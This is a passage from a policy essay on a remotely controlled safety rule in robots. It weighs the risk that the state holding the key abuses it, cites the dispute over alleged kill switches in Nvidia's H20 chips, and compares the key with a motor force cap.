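The most serious danger is that the controlling state might use the key for its own ends. During a trade dispute, it could stop another country's warehouse robots or farm machines. It could also keep the safety rule in foreign robots while removing it from its own army's robots. In the worst case, it could narrow the rule to protect only its own people, as the Solarians did.

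Governments already take this possibility seriously. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or remote "kill switches", and argued that adding them would give hackers and hostile states access. Trump's June 2026 memorandum protects American agencies against the same danger from their own suppliers. Other governments could reasonably demand similar protection for robots with American chips.

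A force cap in a motor controller avoids most of these difficulties because it needs neither a location report nor a remote key. However, it would do little to stop somebody from arming the robot.
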